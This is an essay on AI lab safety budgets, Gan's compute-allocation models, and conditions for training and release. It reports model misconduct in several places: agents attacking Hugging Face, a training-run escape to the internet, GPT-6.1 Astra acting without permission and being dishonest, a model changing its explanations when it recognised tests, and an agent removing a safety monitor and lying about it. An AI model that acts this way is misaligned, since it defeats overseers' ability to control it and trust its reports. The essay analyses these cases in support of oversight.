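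Anthropic has also published the most informative figures on compute, which Gan takes from the registration statement the company filed before selling shares to the public. Paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more in that half-year went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic separately estimated, from best-effort labels, that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute during one week of 2026.

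If that week was typical and research used 73 percent of all compute, safety research used about 4.4 percent. Anthropic spent \$5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so safety's share would be roughly \$240 million for the quarter. The figure may well be lower, because free users and internal use took some of the 73 percent. Anthropic plans its compute as one pool and doesn't assess it by workload, so even the company might struggle to tell whether its safety budget has grown.

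Less is known about OpenAI. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that long-term, foundational research gets most of the company's compute and investment, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). But that category includes research to make models more capable. Researchers have to ask top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models were often refused or got too little to test their ideas. The Superalignment team also had trouble getting compute, despite OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

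### What others have proposed

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government require AI companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute for outside customers and for safety research. In its example, at least 70 percent goes to customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research.

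These proposals are hard to compare directly because one sets a share of research spending and the other sets a share of all compute. In Gan's hypothetical lab, capability and safety research together use 55 percent of compute, and a third of that is about 18 percent of the total. In the AI Futures Project's example, safety would get 25 percent, but the bigger effect would be on capability research, which would fall from 50 percent to at most 5 percent. A lab that met both minimums would develop new models much more slowly.

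A minimum share also requires a definition of safety research. The AI Futures Project points out that some safety work, such as better monitoring, needs a lot of compute while a model is running. If that compute counted, the monitoring overhead that Constantin reported would already cover much of a 25 percent minimum for OpenAI.

### Three uses of compute

In two papers from November 2026, Gan estimates what devoting different shares of resources to safety would achieve. He studies the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The catastrophe he considers is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

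The lab divides its compute $K$, which doubles every six months, into a share $x$ for capability research, $s$ for safety research and $i$ for customers. The three add up to 1. Capability $F$ rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at a monthly rate of

$$\dot{F} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\phi(F)$ is how productive research is at AI capability $F$. It rises tenfold over the period because AI does more of the research. The exponent $\varepsilon$ measures how much compute speeds up research. Gan sets it to 1/2, so a lab that halves its research compute still advances at 71 percent of its former speed. If the lab halves the share of its compute that goes to research throughout the period, the period lasts 4.1 months longer, since total compute keeps growing.

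Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge $S$, which grows at a monthly rate of

$$\dot{S} = \sigma\,y(s), \qquad y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

where $\sigma$ is safety productivity, the knowledge that a lab gains each month if it gives safety 5 percent of its compute. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers also learn by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns.

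Gan writes the hazard, the monthly chance of a catastrophe, as

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term, $h(F)$, is the danger of having a model of that capability for a month. The second is the danger of training a more capable one, which grows with the size of the advance. Every additional $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ units of safety knowledge, $S$, halves both terms. If $H$ is the total hazard over the period, the chance of a catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

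With Gan's value for $\sigma$, these equations give the following speeds of learning.

| Safety's share of compute | Speed of learning, compared with a 5% share | Months to halve the hazard at a given capability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Gan's starting point) | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 18% (a third of all research) | 1.46 | 5.5 |
| 25% (the AI Futures Project's example) | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

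Five times as much compute makes safety research only 62 percent faster. A lab that accepts this estimate should still spend more, but it shouldn't expect five times the protection.

### How productive safety research would have to be

Gan gets his value for $\sigma$ from two judgements by the AI Futures Project. The first is that development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a total hazard of 1.386. The second is that strict regulation, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, would reduce the chance to about 40 percent, a total hazard of 0.511. Gan treats this regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share.

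He then solves for the research productivity, $\sigma$, that would give the pause this effect. If $\sigma$ is 0.086 a month, a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, so 1.386 falls to 0.493. The early model's slight danger during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511. The calculation is sound, but the resulting $\sigma$ is still an opinion because it is derived from one. If the regulation worked mainly by stopping reckless releases, we could infer little about research from the same 40 percent.

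In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan asks whether a government could promise to limit both hazard and delay. He limits the hazard to about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.92 percent combined. He limits the delay of each advance to 12 months, because a rival might otherwise catch up. Development can therefore take at most 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, merely having the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. That is about 57 times the limit. Dividing the hazard by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings. Even if the lab put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so it would need at least

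$$\frac{\ln 57}{0.236} \approx 17.2 \text{ months}$$

where 0.236 is the most safety knowledge it could gain in a month. This fits within 30 months. But if safety research is less than $17.2/30$, or 0.57 times, as productive as Gan estimates, no division of compute can keep both promises.

A productivity of 0.57 wouldn't be enough in practice, because the lab also needs compute to develop the model. Gan shows that 0.69 is enough if the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. By then the lab has four times as much compute, so it can develop the model at the original speed with an eighth of that compute and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 8 percent, but customers would receive nothing for 30 months. Few companies would survive that unless a government required every company to do the same and helped them pay for it.

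The 0.69 figure is also based on the assumption that what researchers learn from early models will still protect people from the final one. If half of that knowledge no longer applied by then, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan estimates for the plan to work.

### What more compute would achieve

Gan's other paper starts from a smaller sacrifice. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the AI services they would have received during the 18 months, about two months' worth. This lets the lab raise safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent without slowing capability research. If it keeps that share throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

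The lab can do better by using more of the safety compute early, when customers also lose less because the models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and gradually returns to 5 percent. It lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent with the same loss of services. A much simpler schedule, which gives safety about 26 percent for roughly the first 12 months and 5 percent after that, lowers the chance to 52 percent.

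Sacrificing more services reduces the risk further, but each extra percent reduces it by less. The results below assume that once development ends, customers can use all the compute that had gone to capability research.

| Services that customers give up | Chance of catastrophe if only customers give up compute | If capability research may also give some up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% |
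| 34.5% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% |

Gan doesn't say which row to choose, because he doesn't put a value on avoiding the catastrophe. But his numbers show how bad the catastrophe would have to be to justify each step. Going from the second row to the third means giving up about four more months of AI services to lower the risk by 17 percentage points. That is worthwhile if a permanent loss of human control would be at least as bad as losing 24 months of services. For the step to the last row, the threshold is about four years. Permanently losing control would be worse than either on almost any view.

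The decision also holds under very different assumptions. Suppose the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 5 percent instead of 75. The first sacrifice then lowers it to 2.6 percent, and is worthwhile if losing control would be at least as bad as about seven years without AI services. Or suppose safety research is only a quarter as productive. A constant share of about 14.5 percent would then lower the chance of catastrophe only from 98 to 97 percent, and losing control would have to be at least as bad as about 15 years without AI services to justify it. That still seems worthwhile for society, though a lab that considered only its own revenue might refuse.

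The decision changes if safety research has no effect at all. Customers would lose services for nothing, and slowing development could make things worse because people would spend longer with dangerous models. Gan calculates that, in this case, a plan like the AI Futures Project's, with 25 percent for safety and 7.7 percent for capability research, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. In ten other versions, where safety research works to some degree, the same type of plan lowers it by 15 to 71 points. A lab deciding whether to expand its budget therefore needs good reason to think that the research works, but not a precise value of $\sigma$.

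Safety knowledge can only reduce the hazard in Gan's equations, so they also leave out the risk of false assurance. Part of any increase in the safety budget should therefore pay for independent checks.

### Who should give up the compute

Labs can take extra compute for safety from what they use to serve customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not delay new models, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives researchers more time to learn before each new model arrives. However, people also spend longer with each existing model, and customers wait longer for better ones.

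Gan compares the two by moving one more percentage point of compute into safety after customers have raised its share to 14.8 percent. He measures services on an index in which each extra unit adds less value the more services customers already have.

| Where the extra point comes from | Reduction in total hazard | Loss of services | Reduction per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
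| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute later | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can't use any of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the compute for safety from capability research rather than from customers removes 25 percent more hazard but delays the end of development by about three days. How much customers lose from that delay depends on how much compute they would receive once development ends. If the lab can immediately use its research chips to serve customers, their share of compute would rise from 35 to 95 percent, so even a short delay deprives them of a lot. If those chips are unsuitable for serving customers, they lose much less. If customers' share would rise above 63.5 percent, the compute for safety should come from their current share, and otherwise it should come from capability research.

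This result depends on how much compute the lab already devotes to capability research. Labs that devote more lose less time for each percentage point they give up. In Gan's calculation, once research takes more than 64 percent of compute, the compute for extra safety should come from research, even if customers could use all the freed compute later. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute went to uses other than serving paying customers. Part of that served free users and Anthropic's own staff, so the research share could still be under 64 percent, but the figures support taking the compute from capability research. Estimates of OpenAI's research share fall on both sides of the 64 percent threshold, at about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025.

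Larger safety budgets also strengthen the case for slowing capability research, because each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more when they have little left. In Gan's main example, once customers have given up about 30 percent of services, it becomes better to take compute from research than from customers. The lab should then make most of the cut to research early, when the models are less dangerous and people lose little by waiting.

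Anthropic has already used both sources for staff. Mathur reports that the first dozens of people it reassigned came mainly from reinforcement learning and pre-training, which make models more capable, and from inference, which runs them for users. People are less interchangeable than chips, because someone who is excellent at speeding up training may need months to become useful in interpretability. Gan doesn't model staff separately, so if a lab is short of people who can design good safety experiments, more chips will help less than his equations imply.

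### Setting the share before the results are in

Gan finds that a regulator can fix constant shares early with little loss. He tests this on 13 possible versions of the technology. In some, safety research is less productive or becomes less useful for stronger models, and in others it also advances capability. For each version, he compares the shares fixed beforehand with the best constant shares a fully informed regulator could have chosen.

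In the ten versions without capability spillover, fixing the shares early never raises the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.28 percentage points. The regulator has already limited how much service customers can lose, and a given share reduces service by the same amount however well the research works. Spending nearly as much on safety as that limit allows is therefore close to the best choice in every version.

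Moving compute to safety reduces the service customers get, but spillovers can make up for some of that loss. Suppose each unit of safety compute also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research, so better models reach customers sooner. A regulator who knew about this spillover could justify moving more compute into safety. In Gan's main example, not knowing about it leaves the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. A lab considering a fixed share should therefore study spillovers first, even if it has to study productivity later.

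Keeping safety's share constant at 14.8 percent also gives a higher chance of catastrophe (58 percent) than letting it peak early (51 or 52 percent). Labs would do better to commit to a schedule that starts high and sets rules for when the share falls. Without those rules, managers could cut it as soon as the chips are useful elsewhere and claim to be following the plan.

The 0.28 points also apply only once someone has chosen how much service to give up. That choice sets the size of the safety budget, and it can depend on how productive safety research is. If the research is very unproductive, a regulator might reasonably spend less on it and slow development in other ways, or give up much more service because a smaller sacrifice wouldn't help. Gan's result therefore doesn't show that 15 percent is the right amount.

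### How far to trust these numbers

Both studies are working papers by one economist, Gan, and their precise percentages describe a hypothetical lab. Gan acknowledges this and says his results are conditional on judgements taken mainly from one forecasting group. He also discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the text, and says he checked all of it. His numerical checks show that the programs solve his equations accurately, but they can't show that AI development follows them.

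Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan reports that one group of forecasters put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods from the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show how little agreement there is. In Gan's model, if the starting risk is lower, giving up the same amount of compute removes fewer percentage points of risk, but this doesn't change whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research.

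Gan's assumption about when the danger ends matters more. In his main examples, the risk ends once AI reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because that AI helps control its successors. If the final model instead stays as dangerous as it was when development ended, and only safety research reduces the danger after that, the chance of catastrophe is over 99 percent even with the extra safety compute. Gan also treats competitors as a fixed 12-month deadline. A real competitor might speed up when it sees a lab slow down, or slow down too if it trusts that lab to keep its word.

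Gan's advice about timing is more useful than any of the percentages. If early safety research still protects people from later models, a lab has good reason to do more of it now, before it knows the exact return. If stronger models will make safety research much more productive, the lab should keep some compute for later. In his main example, Gan finds that moving safety compute towards the end of the period could make sense only if productivity more than tripled over that period.

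### What a lab could measure instead

A lab can replace some of these judgements with its own data, starting with records of how it uses compute. It should record every week how much goes to customers, capability research and safety research, and give outsiders a random sample of jobs to classify. If the lab says that 12 percent of compute is for safety and the outsiders count only 7 percent, the difference is probably work that also makes models more capable. The lab should also track unused capacity, since safety research can use idle chips while taking almost nothing from other work.

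The lab could estimate the effect of extra compute by taking 40 similar safety projects and doubling the compute for 20 of them, chosen by lottery. If Gan is right about diminishing returns, those 20 should make about 21 percent more progress. If researchers learn almost nothing without dedicated compute, the gain should be closer to 41 percent. With only 40 projects the results would be noisy, and someone would have to judge progress without knowing which projects had received more compute, but the results would still be better evidence than an assumption.

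Labs can also measure how well safety knowledge carries over by testing old methods on each new model. Suppose a method cuts serious failures by 80 percent on today's model and by 40 percent on the next. In Gan's units, the method's protection falls by about two-thirds, from $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ to $\ln 1.67 \approx 0.51$. A lab that saw this repeatedly would have less reason to do all its safety research early.

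To measure spillovers, researchers could compare how much a safety project improves general ability with how much a capability project improves it using the same compute. If the safety project produces a fifth of the capability project's gain, Gan's assumption is about right for that project. The comparison should include the tools and training data that other teams take from the safety project, because much of the benefit to capability may come later.

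The hardest quantity to measure is $\sigma$. A lab could count how often its agents take serious unauthorised actions per million hours of work, with and without each new safeguard, and have outside assessors judge how many of those actions could have led to a catastrophe. This would estimate how quickly research reduces one kind of danger. It wouldn't measure the hazard of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the estimate could be too optimistic if models behave better when they detect a test.

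Even a rough lower limit on productivity would be valuable. In the plan that keeps both of Gan's promises, customers lose 13 percent of five years' services if the regulator has to allow for a productivity as low as 0.69 times his estimate. If evidence ruled out anything below the full estimate, customers would lose 4.1 percent under another plan. In that plan, the lab would do only safety research for the first seven and a half months. It would then give safety about 40 percent of its compute, capability research 21 percent and customers the rest until development ended.

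## Making training and release depend on research results

Some safety research projects will fail, however much a lab spends on them. A lab can limit the damage from such failures by setting a go-ahead condition, which is a commitment not to train, use or release a model until a stated safety result exists. If the research fails, the lab has to delay the model and loses time and revenue, but nobody is harmed by a model that wasn't ready.

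*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls promises of this kind "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would first have to make sure customers couldn't easily get it to do so.

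### What a failure then costs

Suppose that 30 percent of a lab's new models have a dangerous flaw. Releasing a flawed model costs 1,000 on average. Holding a model back for three months costs 30 and gives researchers time to remove any flaw.

| How the lab decides | Share of models released with a flaw | Average loss per model |
|---|---|---|
| It releases every model at once | 30% | 300 |
| A judge who is never wrong | 0% | 9 |
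| A judge who passes 10% of flawed models and holds back 10% of sound ones | 3% | 40 |
| A judge who passes 50% of flawed models and holds back 10% of sound ones | 15% | 157 |

With a perfect judge, the lab never loses more than 30 on any model. With the next best judge, about three-quarters of the remaining loss comes from the few flawed models that pass. A go-ahead condition therefore limits the loss when research visibly fails, but not when it only seems to have worked.

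The delay could also last much longer than three months. If nobody can remove the flaw, the lab has to give up the model, the money it spent on training, and the revenue it expected. That loss would be very large, but the lab can estimate it in advance, and it would fall mainly on the company and its customers.

Making a launch depend on a research result also changes who wants the research to succeed. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask for chips that executives preferred to use elsewhere. If the next launch had required the team's result, those executives would have had a reason to supply the chips, but also a reason to press for an easier test.

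### From the condition to the decision

The lab first has to state what triggers the condition, what result satisfies it and which activity has to wait. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. This specifies when the safeguards must be in place, but someone still has to judge whether they are sufficient. A more exact condition might be that a training run can't start until the lab's monitor catches 90 percent of the sabotage planted by an outside team and wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of ordinary tasks.

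Researchers then gather evidence, often for a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries, where they support a decision to deploy a system in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning. Covering development matters because models have broken into other organisations' systems during tests, before their release.

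Karnofsky suggests designing the evidence around a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test a lab could run in principle. For chemical or biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making one. This test would be slow and expensive, so labs would mostly use cheaper ones. A cheaper test is reassuring only if a model that fails it would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

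Someone then has to judge the evidence. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

Finally, the lab has to act on the judgement, and a good rule sets a default for when the judges can't decide. OpenAI introduced such a rule for its monitoring in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Many go-ahead decisions have the opposite default, because the launch date is already set and someone has to find a reason to stop the launch.

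### The conditions that labs set in 2026

Labs had made firmer promises earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found provisions for halting development and deployment if the developer's protections were insufficient.

On 24 February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the old pledge, Anthropic had to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, but it had committed to pausing if they were not. Under the new policy, whether it pauses also depends on how far ahead it thinks it is.

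After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", with the company itself judging how much more was enough. Many training and testing jobs also had to wait until engineers had moved them into more secure environments. This second condition was easier to check, because anyone with access can see whether a job has moved.

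These measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt all output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order.

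About a week after that escape, OpenAI cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. Jain described a comparison with the earlier model rather than a pass mark set in advance, so the decision appears to have been a judgement call. Cancelling the release was still costly, although OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base.

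OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training on 29 September. They cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting specific thresholds that would block further work. Such a threshold is a fixed condition if the lab chooses the number before the run. The safety case as a whole still depends on judgement. OpenAI calls it an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation. OpenAI also asks for written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Zvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff to the approvers, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

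By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. The review is compulsory, but "may" leaves open who besides the people running the project will look at it.

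### Pachocki's shared limits

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs across the industry agree on a limit to how capable their models can become, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he eventually wants a series of limits, each with its own requirement.

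He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Lower scores are better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores mean the three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively. Pachocki expects more major abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

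A limit of 0.70 would be a fixed condition, because a lab either crosses it or doesn't. But Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date. The milestone would also still require judgement, because somebody would have to decide whether a new monitor works well enough to count as a successor.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model dangerous. It measures the first stage of training, but labs add a lot of ability later. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although almost three years separate them. A limit just past GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. Labs also train on different data and split text into tokens differently, and Microsoft's AI chief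 says their scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Pachocki acknowledges most of these weaknesses and wants to use other measurements as well. An outside laboratory could make the scores more comparable by testing every model on the same secret text and counting per character instead of per token. Labs would still need separate limits for abilities added later in training.

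### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January. The announcement doesn't specify what results would settle the decision, so it is left entirely to Anthropic's judgement. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This work is useful, but outsiders can't tell from the number how many issues remain. The company could still publish a list of the results it needs before January and have someone outside check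 them.

Anthropic has also set a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. The rule is easy to check, but the model's use doesn't depend on research results, because the 14 days end whatever researchers find. Amodei wants a law that would make the period 60 to 90 days.

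Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced a six-week delay in training its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days, and shares move for many reasons, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

### Outside evaluators and the power to block

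Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the lab. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded evaluators. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. A safety case could easily include such a claim, so an evaluator who finds it false gives the lab a reason to stop.

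The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Zvi notes that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have reason to be harsh, but they also know how the company handles such requests.

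The evaluators can report a problem, but OpenAI still decides whether to train. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues for legal requirements that go further. According to Mathur, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the model, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risks unacceptable. One proposed ground for blocking is that a model has reached a certain level of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The capability level could be a fixed number, but the regulator would have to judge whether the improvements correspond to it.

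Zvi supports the plan but doubts it would constrain companies. He doesn't know how to specify a risk report that a company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one for its own use. A regulator's power to block training would achieve little if the regulator had to rely on a report the lab wrote to satisfy it.

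### Recording what a judge doesn't understand

A safety case can be convincing even if nobody involved understands the system, especially if an AI model wrote much of the case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way to make the understanding of those judging the case part of the record.

The lab first documents why its understanding is good enough for the decision. It shows that its argument is consistent and rests on evidence, and it explains any conflict with outside knowledge. It also lists its simplifications and explains why each is "true enough" for this purpose. For example, a lab that treats its monitor's mistakes as independent of one another would have to defend that assumption.

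The person who decides then signs a Personal Understanding Statement, in which they claim to understand the decision, the way the lab has framed it, the system in its setting and the safety argument. For each, they have to show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen in a new case, challenge it and revise it. The statement also lists what they don't understand and whether it matters. They can record unease too, since it may point to a problem they can't yet put into words.

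An executive approving a training run might write that she can explain how the sandbox works and predict which alarm an escape attempt would set off, but doesn't know why the monitor missed two incidents last month. If she says the gap doesn't matter, she has to give a reason that an auditor can question. The lab could also require her to stop the run until someone closes any gap she considers important. If something later goes wrong, investigators could check whether she had listed the cause, wrongly dismissed it or never thought of it.

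Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write its code. The exercise raised practical questions about timing, such as what to do about code already in products when someone detects a problem. The team devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so there is no evidence that the method improves decisions. An executive could learn to fill in the form without understanding any more than before. Still, an executive would find it harder to sign a false statement about their own understanding than to approve a document that nobody expects them to have read closely.

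### Tired judges and false results

After a judge holds back a model, the lab may resubmit it month after month. If the judge passes 10 percent of flawed models at each review, and the mistakes are independent, a flawed model has a 41 percent chance of getting through within five attempts. In practice, the mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, but a team that knows why its model failed can also adjust the model to pass the test without removing the flaw. The lab should therefore have to state what it has changed before each new review, and the judge should use some tests that the team hasn't seen.

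Giving each of several people the power to stop a run can help. If three judges each pass 30 percent of flawed models and make independent mistakes, all three will pass only about 3 percent. They will also stop more sound models, 27 percent if each wrongly stops 10 percent. Using the table above, the average loss still falls from about 98 with one judge to about 23 with three. But if all three report to the executive who wants the launch, their mistakes won't be independent. OpenAI has moved some safety work closer to the teams building its models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* explains that this can reveal problems earlier but may make safety staff a weaker counterweight.

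An honest judge may also receive misleading evidence. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reduced misaligned outcomes on one internal test from 18.8 percent to 3.4 percent. But according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the model began to recognise when researchers were watching and changed its explanations to suit them. A condition based only on that test result would have counted this as clear progress. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

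Trusting a flawed method is a more serious mistake under a go-ahead condition, because the model can't go ahead without the result. If there was a 90 percent chance that the lab would have released the same model without the condition, a flawed result would have changed the decision only 10 percent of the time. With the condition, it changes the decision every time, so each flawed method the lab trusts adds ten times as much expected loss. The lab is still safer with the condition than without it, but it has more reason to pay for an independent check of the evidence.

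### If rivals don't wait

Suppose a lab's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the lab releases it now and a 1 percent chance if the lab delays. A less careful rival has a model with a 4 percent chance. If the rival will release its model whether or not the lab delays, the delay removes about one percentage point of risk. The delay increases the total risk only if it raises the chance of the rival's release by more than 25 percentage points, for instance because investors move their money to the rival.

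Labs have written exceptions for competition into their policies. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall risk doesn't rise. Anthropic's February policy also takes competitors into account. If every lab has such an exception, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their conditions.

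A shared limit like Pachocki's would remove some of this pressure. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, although competition law may restrict what they can agree on. A legal requirement would avoid that problem and bind unwilling companies, but only in the countries that pass it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* presents a more hopeful view of domestic rules than of international ones, though it is still fairly pessimistic about both.

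President Trump objects that the United States must stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins", Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports. Amodei shares the concern and rejects a complete pause, but thinks the country can still take reasonable precautions. He puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay could use up between a ninth and a quarter of it. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were just over four months behind. On that estimate, the delay would use up about a third of the lead, and labs couldn't repeat it many times.

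### What a delay withholds

Delaying a model's release deprives its would-be users of its benefits. If a six-week delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the delay is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be at least as bad as going without the new model for about 115 years. A permanent loss of human control would probably be that bad. A single expensive cyberattack might not be, so release conditions meant to prevent ordinary harms should allow shorter delays or a limited release.

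A delay can also hold up safety research. OpenAI's stricter security rules led to significant costs and delays in its research, and the lab gave safety and alignment work priority when moving jobs into secure environments. Without that priority, the rules could have stopped experiments the lab needed to meet its conditions. Altman accepts that safeguards are expensive but says slower progress will be "well worth this cost".

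In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are less sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the disadvantages. If slowing down becomes necessary, they would encourage labs that cross a danger threshold to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or bringing existing AI to more people. This would make waiting cheaper, because chips that can't be used to train the next model could serve customers or run safety experiments.

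### Who should set the conditions

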